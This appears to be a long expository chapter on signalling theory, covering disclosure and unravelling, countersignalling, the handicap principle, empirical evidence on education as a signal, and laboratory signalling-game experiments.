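Unlike a chain store, which can only act tough, a seller may have proof of quality. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie or the law forbids lying. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument in work on warranties published that year.

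Suppose that products have a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally common. Every seller has a certificate of their product's quality and can show it for free. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers pay the average, 3. Sellers of qualities 4 and 5 can get more by showing theirs.
2. Buyers who see no certificate now expect a quality of 1, 2 or 3 and pay 2. A seller of quality 3 therefore shows his certificate.
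3. Only qualities 1 and 2 are left, so buyers pay 1.5 and a seller of quality 2 shows his certificate too.
4. Buyers now know that a seller who shows nothing has quality 1, and they pay 1. He gets the same price whether he shows the certificate or not.

Economists call this *unravelling*. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the best leave the pool first, which lowers the average and drives out the next best. Jeremy Bertomeu has shown that the two processes are equivalent in a general model of disclosure. But in Akerlof's market the owners of good cars keep them, while sellers with certificates get the full value of their products.

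Milgrom's proof is shorter and does not follow the steps. A salesman can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium buyers cannot rate any product below its true quality. Their ratings must also be right on average, so they cannot rate any product above its true quality. This holds even if salesmen can make vague statements. If a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, buyers can infer that it does not exceed the standard by much.

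In Milgrom's second version, buyers have time to take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Buyers then assume that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported.

Disclosure works without a costly signal because sellers can certify their true quality for free, and a seller of quality 2 cannot get a certificate for quality 4 at any price.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

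Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has evidence. Milgrom assumed that buyers could tell when a salesman was holding something back, and left the case where they could not for later work. Ronald Dye analysed that case in 1985.

Suppose that half the sellers of each quality have no certificate and no way to prove that they lack one. Of 100 sellers, 50 then have to stay silent, and their average quality is 3. The ten sellers with a certificate for quality 1 and the ten with one for quality 2 can hide among them. Buyers who see no certificate pay the average quality of these 70 sellers:

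(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.57.

A seller with a certificate for quality 3 still gains by showing it, but a seller with one for quality 2 does not, so unravelling stops there. This hurts sellers who have good products but no evidence. A seller of quality 5 without a certificate gets only 2.57.

If 90 of the 100 sellers have certificates, buyers have more reason to suspect a seller who shows nothing. Only certificate holders of quality 1 hide their certificates, and buyers pay about 1.71 to anyone who shows nothing. As the share of sellers with certificates approaches 100 per cent, this price falls towards 1 and the outcome approaches Milgrom's result.

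Announcing good news can also make the sender look bad. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied cases in which the receiver also has some private information about the sender's quality. The worst sender with a piece of good news then has the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can suggest that the sender has little else to offer. If mediocre senders can have the same news, or if receivers already expect a lot, there are equilibria in which no one announces it. Harbaugh and To tested their predictions on academics' use of "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses.

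### Why the best may not signal

The best senders may avoid a costly signal for a similar reason. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too Cool for School?*, called this *countersignalling*. It requires at least three types of sender and some other source of information about each sender's type, which may be unreliable.

For example, suppose that consultants are worth 1, 2 or 3 to a client, who pays what he expects a consultant to be worth. He sees whether the consultant has a certificate, and he also hears a good or bad report from a former customer. The following numbers allow an equilibrium in which only medium-quality consultants buy the certificate:

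| Quality | Worth | Chance of a good report | Cost of certificate | Keeps with certificate | Expects without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| High | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The client pays 2 to a consultant with a certificate, whatever the report. Without a certificate, he pays 3 after a good report and 1 after a bad one. High-quality consultants could buy the certificate for less than anyone else, but they go without it because the client would take them for medium quality if they had one. Medium-quality consultants would like to go without it too, but they would probably get a bad report and be taken for low quality.

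In Spence's model a higher type never signals less than a lower one, whatever wages employers offer. The proof applies only when everyone with the same education earns the same wage. Here, however, the client pays uncertified consultants either 3 or 1, and only the high-quality ones are certain to get 3.

In another equilibrium, both medium- and high-quality consultants buy the certificate. If the two types are equally common, the client pays 2.8 to a consultant with a certificate and a good report, so high-quality consultants keep 2.6. They stay with the certificate only if the client would think badly of an uncertified consultant with a good report. But low-quality consultants never get good reports, and medium-quality ones keep 1.8 on average with the certificate and would get at most 1.5 without it. Only a high-quality consultant could gain by going without it, so the reasoning behind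 the intuitive criterion rules out this equilibrium in favour of countersignalling.

Such reasoning is demanding, but Feltovich and colleagues found in an experiment that people can learn to countersignal.

### The peacock's tail as a handicap

A similar problem arises in biology, where a peahen gains by choosing a healthy mate and an unhealthy peacock gains by looking healthy. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable signal because it is a burden that only a strong male could survive. He described the tail as "a kind of test", and later extended this idea, the *handicap principle*, to animal signals in general.

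*The Handicap Principle*, a critical history by Penn and Számadó (2019), lists three early mathematical models that failed to support the principle. A female who chooses a handicapped male may pass his handicap on to her offspring, which can cancel the benefit of his good genes. Richard Dawkins objected that Zahavi's logic would favour males with one leg and one eye.

In 1977 Zahavi suggested that males might instead adjust their displays to their condition, because a display of a given size burdens a strong male less than a weak one. Penn and Számadó regard this as a separate hypothesis, nearly identical to Spence's model. In 1990 Alan Grafen turned Zahavi's 1977 idea into an influential mathematical model and concluded that it vindicated the handicap principle.

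Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give a simple version of Grafen's model. Male quality *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A male with a display of size *s* has a fitness of *r*^0.3 × *q*^*s*, where *r* is the quality that females attribute to him. The first factor can stand for mating success and the second for survival. If females judge correctly and the worst males do not display, a male's best display is

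*s* = 0.3 ln(ln 0.2 / ln *q*).

A male of quality 0.8 has a display of about 0.59 and an 88 per cent chance of surviving. A male of quality 0.5 has a display of 0.25 and an 84 per cent chance. If the second male copied the first male's display, his chance of surviving would drop to 66 per cent, while his mating success would rise only from 0.81 to 0.94. His fitness would fall from 0.68 to 0.62, so he does not exaggerate.

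Honest males bear a substantial burden in this model, which seems to support Zahavi. Grafen wrote that if a trait signals quality, "then it must be a handicap".

### The cost of cheating and the cost of honesty

Lachmann and colleagues replied that honesty depends on how much harm a cheat would suffer, and that honest senders may suffer almost none. In their simplest example, signalling any quality up to one's own is harmless and signalling a higher one is fatal, so everyone signals their true quality and comes to no harm. The certificates in the disclosure example work the same way.

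They also showed that the cost does not have to jump. An honest male must not gain by exaggerating slightly, so the cost must rise as fast as the benefit at his honest signal. This fixes the slope of the cost curve at that point, but not its height. If the curve is nearly flat until just below the honest signal and then turns sharply upwards, the honest signal has almost no cost. They constructed such smooth curves for a version of Grafen's model, with the costs of honest signals below 0.01. Grafen had found high costs because he assumed that survival had the form *q*^*s*, which changes only gradually with the size of the display.

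This agrees with Spence. With a raise of 1, his incentive constraints are a₁*y*\* > 1 for less able workers and a₂*y*\* < 1 for able ones. Cheating must therefore cost more than the raise, while honest signalling must cost less than the raise but has no minimum cost. If a unit of education costs less able workers 1 and able workers 0.001, a requirement of 1.01 units separates them, and the able workers' cost is about a thousandth of the raise. Rasmusen similarly noted that education could reveal ability even if able people enjoyed it.

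The reply contradicts a common reading of Spence, that a degree is credible because graduates bore a high cost to get it. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, note that Spence never required honest people to bear such a cost.

The reply weakens any general claim that signalling is wasteful. Signalling uses up a share β/(β + σ) of the gain from being recognised, where σ measures the cost advantage of better types. This share is half if σ equals β, but only 1 per cent if σ is 99 times as large as β. The waste in Spence's examples therefore depends on costs that differ only moderately between types, and real costs may differ much more.

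### Where a steep penalty could come from

A signal can be honest without burdening honest senders much only if the penalty for exaggerating starts close to each sender's true quality. Other animals can impose such a penalty, but Lachmann and colleagues doubted that the burden of growing a tail could match a peacock's quality so precisely. They compared the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib is thought to indicate fighting ability. The bib takes few resources to grow, but other sparrows can test its owner by approaching or starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates with him, and by the time his offspring show their quality, it is too late to punish him.

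They predicted that animals would use cheap signals when their interests agree or when the receiver can check the claim, and costly ones otherwise. The sparrow may be an unreliable example, however. One recent article is titled *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status*.

The same reasoning can explain why people often believe what others say. If a car does 20 miles per gallon, a dealer who claims 30 may face an angry customer or a lawsuit, while one who claims 10 probably will not. Dealers can exaggerate as easily as they can tell the truth, but the penalty for exaggerating can keep them honest. Bonds and penalties for software agents rely on the same principle.

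Punishment has two weaknesses. Receivers sometimes misread an honest signal and punish its sender, so even honest signalling carries a risk. Punishing a cheat may also leave the punisher worse off, and Lachmann and colleagues did not explain why anyone would keep doing it.

### From costs to trade-offs

Signalling can separate types even when they all face the same costs. In a 1991 model by Charles Godfray, a nestling knows how hungry it is but its parent does not. Begging costs every nestling the same, perhaps because the noise attracts predators, but a hungrier one gains more from being fed, so it is willing to beg harder. Spence's workers all value a raise equally, so in his model only a difference in cost can separate them.

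Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, combine the two cases by comparing what each type gains and loses when it changes its signal. They prove that honest signals can have any cost in equilibrium, or even benefit the sender. Part of this freedom comes from adding to a sender's payoff a sum that depends on his type but not on his signal. Such a sum cannot change which signal is best for him, just as a fixed grant to able people could not help education reveal ability. If, as most earlier models assumed, the worst senders bear no cost and the cost always rises with the signal, honest signals still have a cost.

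Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the distinction with 196 students in Budapest. A sender of high or low quality chose between two signals and earned 1,200 forints if a receiver then gave him a resource. Receivers earned money by giving the resource to high-quality senders and refusing low-quality ones. In the main condition, choosing the stronger signal over the weaker one cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize, and high-quality senders an extra 200.

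In this condition, 71 per cent of signals matched the sender's type, compared with 56 per cent when the stronger signal cost both types 1,500 more and 49 per cent when the two signals cost the same. Számadó and colleagues also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, paid nothing or received 100. This made no significant difference to honesty, contrary to the handicap principle. But senders who received 100 for the stronger signal would have received 300 for the weaker one, so they still gave up 200.

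The results only partly support the theory. Receivers in the main condition made the right decision 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and many high-quality senders did not use the stronger signal even in the last rounds.

The evidence that honest signals are costly for animals is mixed. Számadó and colleagues cite research in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. Such findings count against the handicap principle, but they do not test whether cheating would be costly. Testing that requires making an animal exaggerate its signal. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains that this is difficult with nestlings because well-fed chicks do not beg voluntarily, and drugs that may make them beg more also interfere with their immune systems.

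## Evidence on whether education works as a signal, from 1986

Over the past century, each additional year of schooling has brought Americans about 5 to 10 per cent more pay, according to Autor's lecture notes. Spence's model can explain this even if schooling teaches nothing. The older *human-capital* explanation, developed by the economists Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer, is that educated people earn more because they have learned something useful, and it can account for the pay difference too.

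In the human-capital model, someone who could earn 50,000 dollars a year gives up that sum to study for one more year. If savings earn 8 per cent, the extra year has to raise later pay by about 4,000 dollars a year to be worth it. If it raised pay by more, more people would study, so the return to schooling should stay close to the interest rate. Signalling theory doesn't predict a return near the interest rate, but it is consistent with one. Both explanations otherwise predict that educated people produce more, earn more and study while they are young. Even sending a random group of people to college would not show which explanation is right, because the group would be expected to earn more under either one.

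Researchers have looked for people with the same skills but different credentials, or the same credentials but different skills. In one early test, researchers instead looked at people whose schooling should not have changed.

### School-leaving laws and the people they do not bind

Suppose a law makes everyone in Spence's two-type example acquire at least 0.3 units of education. Less able workers comply, earn 1 and keep 0.7. Able workers already had 1 unit, which meets the requirement. But a less able worker who got 1 unit and earned 2 would now keep 1, which is more than 0.7. Able workers therefore need 1.3 units so that less able workers don't gain by copying them. If able workers were studying only for the skills, the law would give them no reason to get more education.

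Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, found that compulsory attendance laws in American states raised enrolment in age groups that the laws did not directly affect, and concluded that the human-capital explanation was wrong.

Graetz (2017), in *Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning*, reports another possible reason for the pattern. Fabian Lange and Robert Topel replied that states may raise the leaving age when education is becoming more valuable, in which case people would stay in school longer whether or not the law applied to them.

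In 2001 Kelly Bedard tested a related prediction, that better access to university can increase the number of high-school dropouts. The pure human-capital model does not predict this. Suppose that 100 people stop after high school, 20 of them worth 40 dollars an hour to an employer and 80 worth 25, and that employers pay them all the average, 28. The 20 want to go to university but can't. If a new university admits them, employers pay the remaining high-school graduates only 25, and some of those no longer find it worthwhile to finish school. Graetz describes Bedard's American evidence for this as suggestive.

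### The same test score with and without a diploma

Americans who leave high school early can take a set of exams for an equivalency certificate called the GED. About half a million people earned one in 1996. States could set a higher pass mark than the national minimum, so scores that earned a certificate in Texas might not earn one in New York. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, used this difference to compare people with the same scores, only some of whom had the certificate. They matched the scores of people who took the exams in 1990 with Social Security records of their later earnings.

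Pay also differs between states for other reasons. To allow for this, Tyler and colleagues looked at candidates who had scored high enough to pass in either group of states. Suppose, for example, that candidates with marginal scores earn 1,500 dollars a year more in the states with the lower pass mark, and candidates with higher scores earn 500 dollars more there. The 500 dollars can't come from the certificate, since all the higher scorers have one, so the certificate's effect is the remaining 1,000 dollars.

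Tyler and colleagues estimated by this method that the certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 per cent. They found no statistically significant effect for dropouts from minority groups, which they called a puzzle. Both results apply only to people who barely passed or would have passed elsewhere.

Later studies of the GED found less evidence that it raises earnings. Jepsen, Mueser and Troske, in *Labor-Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, used state records and accounted for people retaking the test after failing. They found no significant effect on women's earnings, and a gain for men only in the second year after the test. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared Texans who earned the certificate before the state raised its pass mark in 1997 with Texans who failed afterwards with the same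 scores. They found that the certificate did not raise earnings. They also found some evidence that this was because Texas had used a low pass mark for years, which would make sense if employers had come to expect little of certificate holders.

Ordinary high-school diplomas allow a similar comparison where students must pass an exit exam to get one. Students who barely pass and students who barely fail should be nearly identical, since luck on the day decides who passes. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared the earnings of these two groups using data from Texas. They reasoned that a diploma itself cannot make anyone more productive, so any gain in earnings from holding one must come from its value as a signal. They found little evidence of a gain.

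Graetz argues that comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish signalling from human capital, whatever the result. Suppose that workers with diplomas produce 30 dollars an hour on average, those without produce 24, and everyone close to the pass mark produces 27. An employer who sees the diploma but not the score pays 30 to someone who passed by one mark and 24 to someone who failed by one. The researcher finds a gain of 6 dollars whether people with diplomas produce more because they learned more or because they were already more talented. This gain measures what Graetz calls the diploma's *information value*.

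A positive result, like the one for white GED candidates, therefore shows that employers cannot see everything they want to know and use the credential to infer the rest. This is essential to Spence's model, but it is also true of a human-capital model in which employers cannot see what people have learned. A result of zero is just as ambiguous, because employers may already know enough about the applicants or may learn nothing from the diploma. The students who barely failed in Texas had also spent about as long in school as those who barely passed, and employers may treat those years themselves as a signal.

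### The same degree with less teaching

A reform at the Universidad de los Andes, Colombia's top-ranked university, allowed the opposite comparison. In 2006 it cut its economics and business degrees from four and a half years to four, removing 20 per cent of the required credits in economics and 14 per cent in business. The university admitted students by national exam scores and had more applicants than places, so the easier degree did not let in weaker students. Average entry scores and graduation rates did not fall. If employers valued the degree only for what it showed about the person who earned it, graduates' pay should not have changed.

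Arteaga (2018), in *The effect of human capital on earnings*, compared graduates of Los Andes, a leading Colombian university that had shortened its degrees, with graduates of other leading Colombian universities that had not. After the change, the wages of Los Andes graduates fell by about 16 per cent in economics and 13 per cent in business relative to the others. She concluded that signalling cannot be the only function of a degree.

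Law graduates of Los Andes, whose degree had not changed, had no such fall in pay, which suggests that the fall was not caused by something else that happened to the university at the same time. Arteaga also found similar results for students who had enrolled before the reform and then studied under the new curriculum, so the shorter degree could not have influenced their choice of Los Andes.

Part of the loss seems to have come from recruitment. Colombia's central bank tested applicants' specific knowledge with a written exam or a presentation. It hired 27 per cent of Los Andes applicants who had studied under the old curriculum and 6 per cent of those who had studied under the new one. Relative to applicants from other universities, Los Andes applicants' chance of being hired fell by 17 percentage points. The courses that the reform made optional included monetary policy.

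These falls in pay are large for the loss of half a year, and lost skill may not explain all of them. Employers told Arteaga that professors of elective courses often helped students with job offers and referrals, so students who took fewer electives also lost contacts. When she used a comparison group of the programmes that had best matched Los Andes before the reform, the estimated fall for economics ranged from 7 to 13 per cent. She rejects the pure signalling model, in which education teaches nothing, but doesn't measure how much signalling remains.

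Graetz cites a 2015 study that tested directly whether school teaches anything. It compared Swedish men who took cognitive tests for military service on dates that varied by chance. Ten more days of school raised their scores by 1 per cent of a standard deviation, while ten more days out of school had almost no effect. At that rate, a school year of 180 days would add nearly a fifth of a standard deviation.

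In China, by contrast, a reform that began in 1980 added a year to primary school without adding any coursework. Alex Eble and Feng Hu found that the extra year raised wages by only 2 per cent. They concluded that signalling plays an important part in the return to primary schooling, since the return to a normal year is much higher. But Arteaga points out that a year with no new material is a poor test of what students learn in a normal year.

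*Unbundling Returns to Postsecondary Degrees and Skills* (2024), which also studies Colombian graduates, estimates the returns to degrees and to measured skills such as literacy, numeracy and foreign languages. Scoring one standard deviation higher in a skill predicts only 1 to 3 per cent more pay, while graduates of academic programmes and of universities with better reputations earn more than graduates of public vocational programmes. The paper concludes that degrees and skills capture different kinds of human capital. But signalling would also make degrees pay more than the measured skills can explain.

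### What employers learn after hiring

Employers in Spence's example set pay by education for as long as a worker stays. Real employers can watch people work and change their pay. In 2001, Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret worked out how researchers could detect this using intelligence test results, which researchers often have but employers never saw. If employers learn about workers by watching them, pay should depend less on schooling and more on the test result as workers gain experience, because the test result predicts the performance that employers are beginning to see.

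Lange found this pattern in 2007 in a long-running American survey of young people. He estimated that the gap between what workers produce and what employers think they produce halves within three years.

If each year of work is equally informative to employers, and half of their initial error remains after three years, the share remaining after *t* years is 3/(3 + *t*), or a quarter after nine years. A less able worker who passed as able would start with the full raise and gradually lose it. Over a forty-year career, he would collect about eight years' worth of the raise instead of forty, before allowing for interest.

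This also reduces the amount of education that able workers need. In Spence's two-type example, a less able worker would gain only a fifth of the original raise by passing as able. The lowest education requirement that separates the types would fall from 1 unit to 0.2, and its cost to an able worker would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Able workers also have less reason to signal, because employers would eventually recognise them without it.

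Lange combined his estimate of how quickly employers learn about workers with estimates of what schooling costs. For reasonable values, signalling accounted for less than 15 per cent of the return to schooling. The calculation assumes that all employers learn about a worker at the same rate. If a worker's current employer were the only one to find out that he was able, it would be under less pressure to raise his pay.

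Graetz shows that diploma comparisons can measure how fast employers learn, although they can't distinguish signalling from human capital. People just above and just below a pass mark are equally productive, so any difference in their pay comes from employers' mistakes and should disappear as employers correct them. He cites a 2017 study by Pauline Khoo and Ben Ost of American students who had just qualified or just failed to qualify for Latin honours, such as *cum laude*. Honours raised wages in the first two years after graduation but not in the third. Employers might correct their mistakes even sooner than this suggests, because graduates with honours may get more training in their first job, which could keep their wages higher after employers have stopped caring about the honours.

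### Separating the private return from the social return

The *private return* to schooling is the increase in a worker's pay, and the *social return*, in these models, is the increase in the worker's output. If education is partly a signal, the private return is larger, because employers also pay for the ability they infer from schooling.

Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, estimated how much schooling raises output and how much it is worth as a signal, using a Norwegian reform that lengthened compulsory schooling in different municipalities at different times. Suppose an extra year raises a worker's output by 5 per cent, and employers usually add another 3 per cent to his pay because people who choose the extra year tend to be more able. If employers do not know that a law forced him to stay in school, they pay him 8 per cent more. If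 they do know, they learn nothing about his ability from the extra year and pay only 5 per cent more, so the value of the signal is the 3 per cent difference.

Aryal and colleagues assumed that employers could see the reform when it took place in the central municipality of a local labour market, but not when it took place in an outlying one. They estimated a private return of 7.9 per cent, of which 70 per cent came from higher productivity and 30 per cent, or about 2.4 percentage points, came from signalling.

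The method answers Graetz's objection because it uses changes in how much schooling people get, not just in whether they hold a diploma. Its weak point is the assumption about what employers knew. If many employers knew about the reform in outlying municipalities, the estimated private return is too low. If employers in the central municipalities often overlooked the reform, the estimated social return is too high. Either error makes the estimated share due to signalling too low.

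These studies make it unlikely that education only signals ability or only builds skill. Los Andes graduates who had taken fewer courses earned less than others with the same entry scores, and Swedish conscripts' test scores rose with time in school, so education does more than signal. But some credentials raise the pay of people who are no more productive than those without them, at least for a few years, so employers also use education to guess at ability.

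The size of the signalling share is still disputed. Lange's upper bound of 15 per cent is half the Norwegian estimate, although he worked on both. The two figures come from different countries and rest on different assumptions, and the Norwegian figure is for people whom a law kept in school, not people deciding whether to go to university. Studies of the GED conflict more directly, since they examine the same certificate but have found anything from no gain to a gain of 19 per cent.

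### Employers who can judge ability directly

Credentials may pay in some markets and not in others because employers differ in how well they can judge people without them. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) adds this difference to Spence's model. Each firm sees an applicant's education and gets its own imperfect information about ability, for instance from a test, an interview or a trial period. Some firms judge ability better than others, but each can hire only one worker, so the best judges cannot hire everybody.

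In one version, firms never reject an able applicant but sometimes accept a less able one. With Spence's numbers, an able worker keeps 1.5 after paying for the education that separates the types, so he would accept a wage of 1.5 if he could skip that education. A firm that pays this wage breaks even if half the applicants it accepts are able. Suppose there are 60 less able workers and 40 able ones, and half of the able workers skip education. The firm then faces 60 less able applicants and 20 able ones, so it must screen out at least 40 of the 60 to break even. Firms that can screen out more than 40 make a profit. Firms that can't screen out 40 hire educated workers at 2 or less able ones at 1.

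If all 40 able workers skipped education, a firm would need to screen out only 20 of the less able, so more firms could hire without requiring education. If none of them skipped it, even a firm that judged ability perfectly would find no uneducated worker worth 1.5. The same market can therefore have several equilibria, with different numbers of able workers getting an education. There is always an equilibrium in which all of them do, but everyone would prefer one with less signalling.

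The model also removes an odd feature of Spence's, in which even a tiny share of less able workers makes all the able ones study. With expert employers, there is always an equilibrium in which signalling disappears as less able workers become rarer.

In a second version, firms never mistake a less able applicant for an able one, but they fail to recognise some able ones. Able workers whom many firms recognise skip education and earn their full productivity. Those who are harder to recognise also skip it but accept a lower wage, and the hardest to recognise get an education to prove their ability. Equally productive people end up with different schooling and different pay. This differs from countersignalling, in which the best workers avoid a certificate because it would make them look mediocre. In this version a certificate would never count against able workers, and those who skip it do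 so because they can get by without it.

In Kurlat and Scheuer's model, workers learn nothing from education, so the expert employers judge only talent. The Colombian central bank's exam also tested what applicants had learned, and a degree from the country's top university did not make up for the missing courses.

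## How people and learning algorithms come to read signals, 1985–2026

Economists have recreated signalling games in the laboratory because labour-market data do not show what employers would believe about an education level that nobody chooses. In the laboratory, they can set each worker's ability, fix the cost of education and watch how players respond to signals over many rounds. More recently, computer scientists have had learning algorithms play similar games.

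### Spence's game in the laboratory

Ross Miller and Charles Plott published an early signalling experiment in 1985. Sellers knew whether their goods were high-grade or low-grade and could add extra quality, which cost less for high-grade goods. Buyers saw the extra quality but not the grade. The grades separated in some markets but not in others.

In *Job-market signaling and screening*, Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008) tested Spence's game. A worker was worth either 10 or 50 to an employer, with equal probability. Education did not raise output, and it cost a less able worker 45 and an able one 9. Two or three employers saw whether the worker was educated and bid for him, and the highest bidder hired him. In the pooling equilibrium, nobody studies and the wage is 30. In the separating equilibrium, only able workers study, and employers pay 50 to educated workers and 10 to the rest. Under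 the intuitive criterion, employers attribute an unexpected signal only to types that could gain from sending it, which leaves only the separating equilibrium.

The experiment had 126 participants, who played 48 rounds with changing partners and took turns as worker and employer. In half of the sessions the employers moved first and offered one wage with education and another without. This screening version has only the separating equilibrium. In the last six or eight rounds, behaviour in the four versions compared with theory as follows:

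| Version | Less able who studied | Able who studied | Wage without education | Wage with education |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Signalling, 2 employers | 0% | 65% | 13.6 | 29.4 |
| Signalling, 3 employers | 8% | 83% | 19.8 | 40.9 |
| Screening, 2 employers | 15% | 92% | 22.3 | 41.3 |
| Screening, 3 employers | 0% | 62% | 27.3 | 43.0 |
| Separating equilibrium | 0% | 100% | 10 | 50 |
| Pooling equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 30 | – |

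Employers could clearly learn something from a worker's education, but many able workers never got any, partly because employers paid too little for it. In the last rounds with two employers and signalling, everyone who studied was able and so worth 50, yet the winning bid averaged only 29. Adding a third employer raised wages in the signalling version, although two should be enough in theory.

Kübler and colleagues found significantly more separation with signalling than with screening. One might expect the opposite, since a worker with screening only has to compare two offers, while a worker who moves first has to guess how employers will read his choice. Wages may explain the result. Over all 48 rounds, three employers who moved first offered educated workers an average of only 7.6 more than uneducated ones, which did not cover an able worker's education cost of 9. With signalling, the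 difference was about 13.

### Games built to test the refinements

Kübler and colleagues' game contrasts separation with pooling. Banks, Camerer and Porter designed six games to compare the refinements with one another in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (working paper 1990, published 1994). Each game had two pooling equilibria, one that satisfied a particular refinement and one that failed it but satisfied all the weaker ones. The sender had two equally likely types and three possible signals, one of which was sent in neither equilibrium, and the receiver had three possible responses.

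In the game for the intuitive criterion, type 1 gets 3 and type 2 gets 2 if both send the second signal. With the first signal, type 1 could get at most 2, but type 2 could get 3. A receiver who applies the criterion infers that the first signal came from type 2 and responds the way type 2 wants, so type 2 switches. The only equilibrium that satisfies the criterion is the one in which both types send the first signal.

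The participants in the 13 sessions were students from three American universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Each group played a game for at least ten rounds, with random partners, before moving on to another game. The table shows how play divided in rounds six to ten. Universal divinity is a strict form of divinity, close to D1, and "never a weak best response" is stricter still.

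| Test that separates the two equilibria | Passing equilibrium | Failing equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Some belief must justify every response | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Strategic stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The table is harder to interpret because the tests are nested, though the first two rows appear to support the simpler refinements. Both equilibria in the third row satisfy the intuitive criterion, and together they account for only 53 per cent of play. In every row except the last two, whether players choose the equilibrium that passes also depends on what else attracts them in that game. Banks and colleagues concluded that no refinement predicted well in every game.

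Most departures from equilibrium came from senders. Receivers usually responded well to the types actually sending each signal. Senders tended to choose the signal from the equilibrium that gave their own type a higher payoff, so they often separated where theory predicted pooling. In the game above, 90 per cent of type-2 senders chose the first signal, but only half of type-1 senders did, because type 1 does better in the other equilibrium. More practice helped in only some games. When subjects played this same game for 20 rounds, every outcome in the last ten was the one the intuitive criterion selects. Play in the game for universal divinity had still not settled after 20 rounds.

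*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* later tested the criterion where Stiglitz had thought it least convincing, in games where all types would be better off without the signal. In the experiment, firms that knew their own value could burn money to impress investors. The paper reports that the criterion's logic often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone, and that the amount a valuable firm could earn by breaking away and proving its type mattered more.

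### How subjects reached the equilibrium that the criterion rejects

In 1992 Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt showed that experimenters could steer people to the "wrong" equilibrium by changing the payoffs. Suehiro's Japanese review of signalling experiments, *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化* (2007), describes Brandts and Holt's two most important games, both based on Spence's model.

Two-thirds of the workers were able. Each worker chose whether to get education, and an employer then gave him a managerial or a menial job. The employer earned more by giving able workers managerial jobs and less able workers menial ones, so a managerial job was the employer's better choice for any worker more likely to be able than not. Both games had two pooling equilibria, one in which every worker gets education and one in which none does, and every worker gets a managerial job in both. The intuitive criterion allows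 only the equilibrium with education.

In the first game, subjects reached that equilibrium. In the first four rounds, all 40 able workers got education, while 19 of the 24 less able ones did not. Employers gave managerial jobs to 44 of the 45 educated workers and menial jobs to 14 of the 19 without education. Less able workers then started getting education too.

The second game reversed this starting pattern. A less able worker earned 190 in a managerial job and 10 in a menial one without education, and 160 and 100 with it. For an able worker, education was the riskier choice, giving 190 in a managerial job and 10 in a menial one, compared with 160 in a managerial job without education. The criterion still rejects the equilibrium in which nobody studies, because a less able worker already gets 190 there and could not gain by studying, while an able one gets 160 and could get 190.

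But new players had no reason to expect employers to respond to education in any particular way. If workers thought the two jobs equally likely whether or not they studied, a less able worker would expect a payoff of 130 with education and 100 without, while an able one would expect 100 with education and more without. In the first six rounds, 11 of the 21 less able workers studied and 31 of the 51 able ones did not. Employers gave managerial jobs to 35 of the 41 uneducated workers but only 14 of the 31 educated ones.

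The payoffs then led workers away from education. Less able workers had averaged about 111 with education and 172 without it, so they had good reason to stop studying. Able workers had averaged 118 with education, while most of those without it had earned 160. In the last six rounds, 49 of the 72 plays ended with an uneducated worker in a managerial job, which is the outcome in the equilibrium the criterion rejects.

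Employers' distrust of educated workers was unjustified at first. In the first six rounds, 20 of the 31 workers who studied were able, so an employer who knew only that a worker had studied had more reason to offer a managerial job than to withhold one. The distrust did not lead to more mistakes, however, because employers happened to place 21 of the 31 correctly, one more than if they had given them all managerial jobs. In the last six rounds only 16 workers studied, and 9 of them were less able. By then the distrust was justified, and most of the able workers who might have proved it wrong had stopped studying.

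Brandts and Holt concluded that a theory of which equilibrium people reach "should be based on properties of the adjustment process". Their follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), again changed payoffs without changing the set of equilibria and found different patterns of adjustment. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* later tested Brandts and Holt's account against a more general model of learning. Their account correctly predicted which strategies people would switch to, but not how fast.

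Suehiro thinks Brandts and Holt went too far in rejecting the criterion. It applies to players who already understand which equilibrium they are in and can only guess what an unused signal would mean. Employers in the second game had seen dozens of educated workers by the time play settled, so their belief rested partly on experience. This is a fair defence of the criterion's logic, but it is less useful for predicting real markets, where employers also draw on experience.

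### When imitation forces a stronger signal

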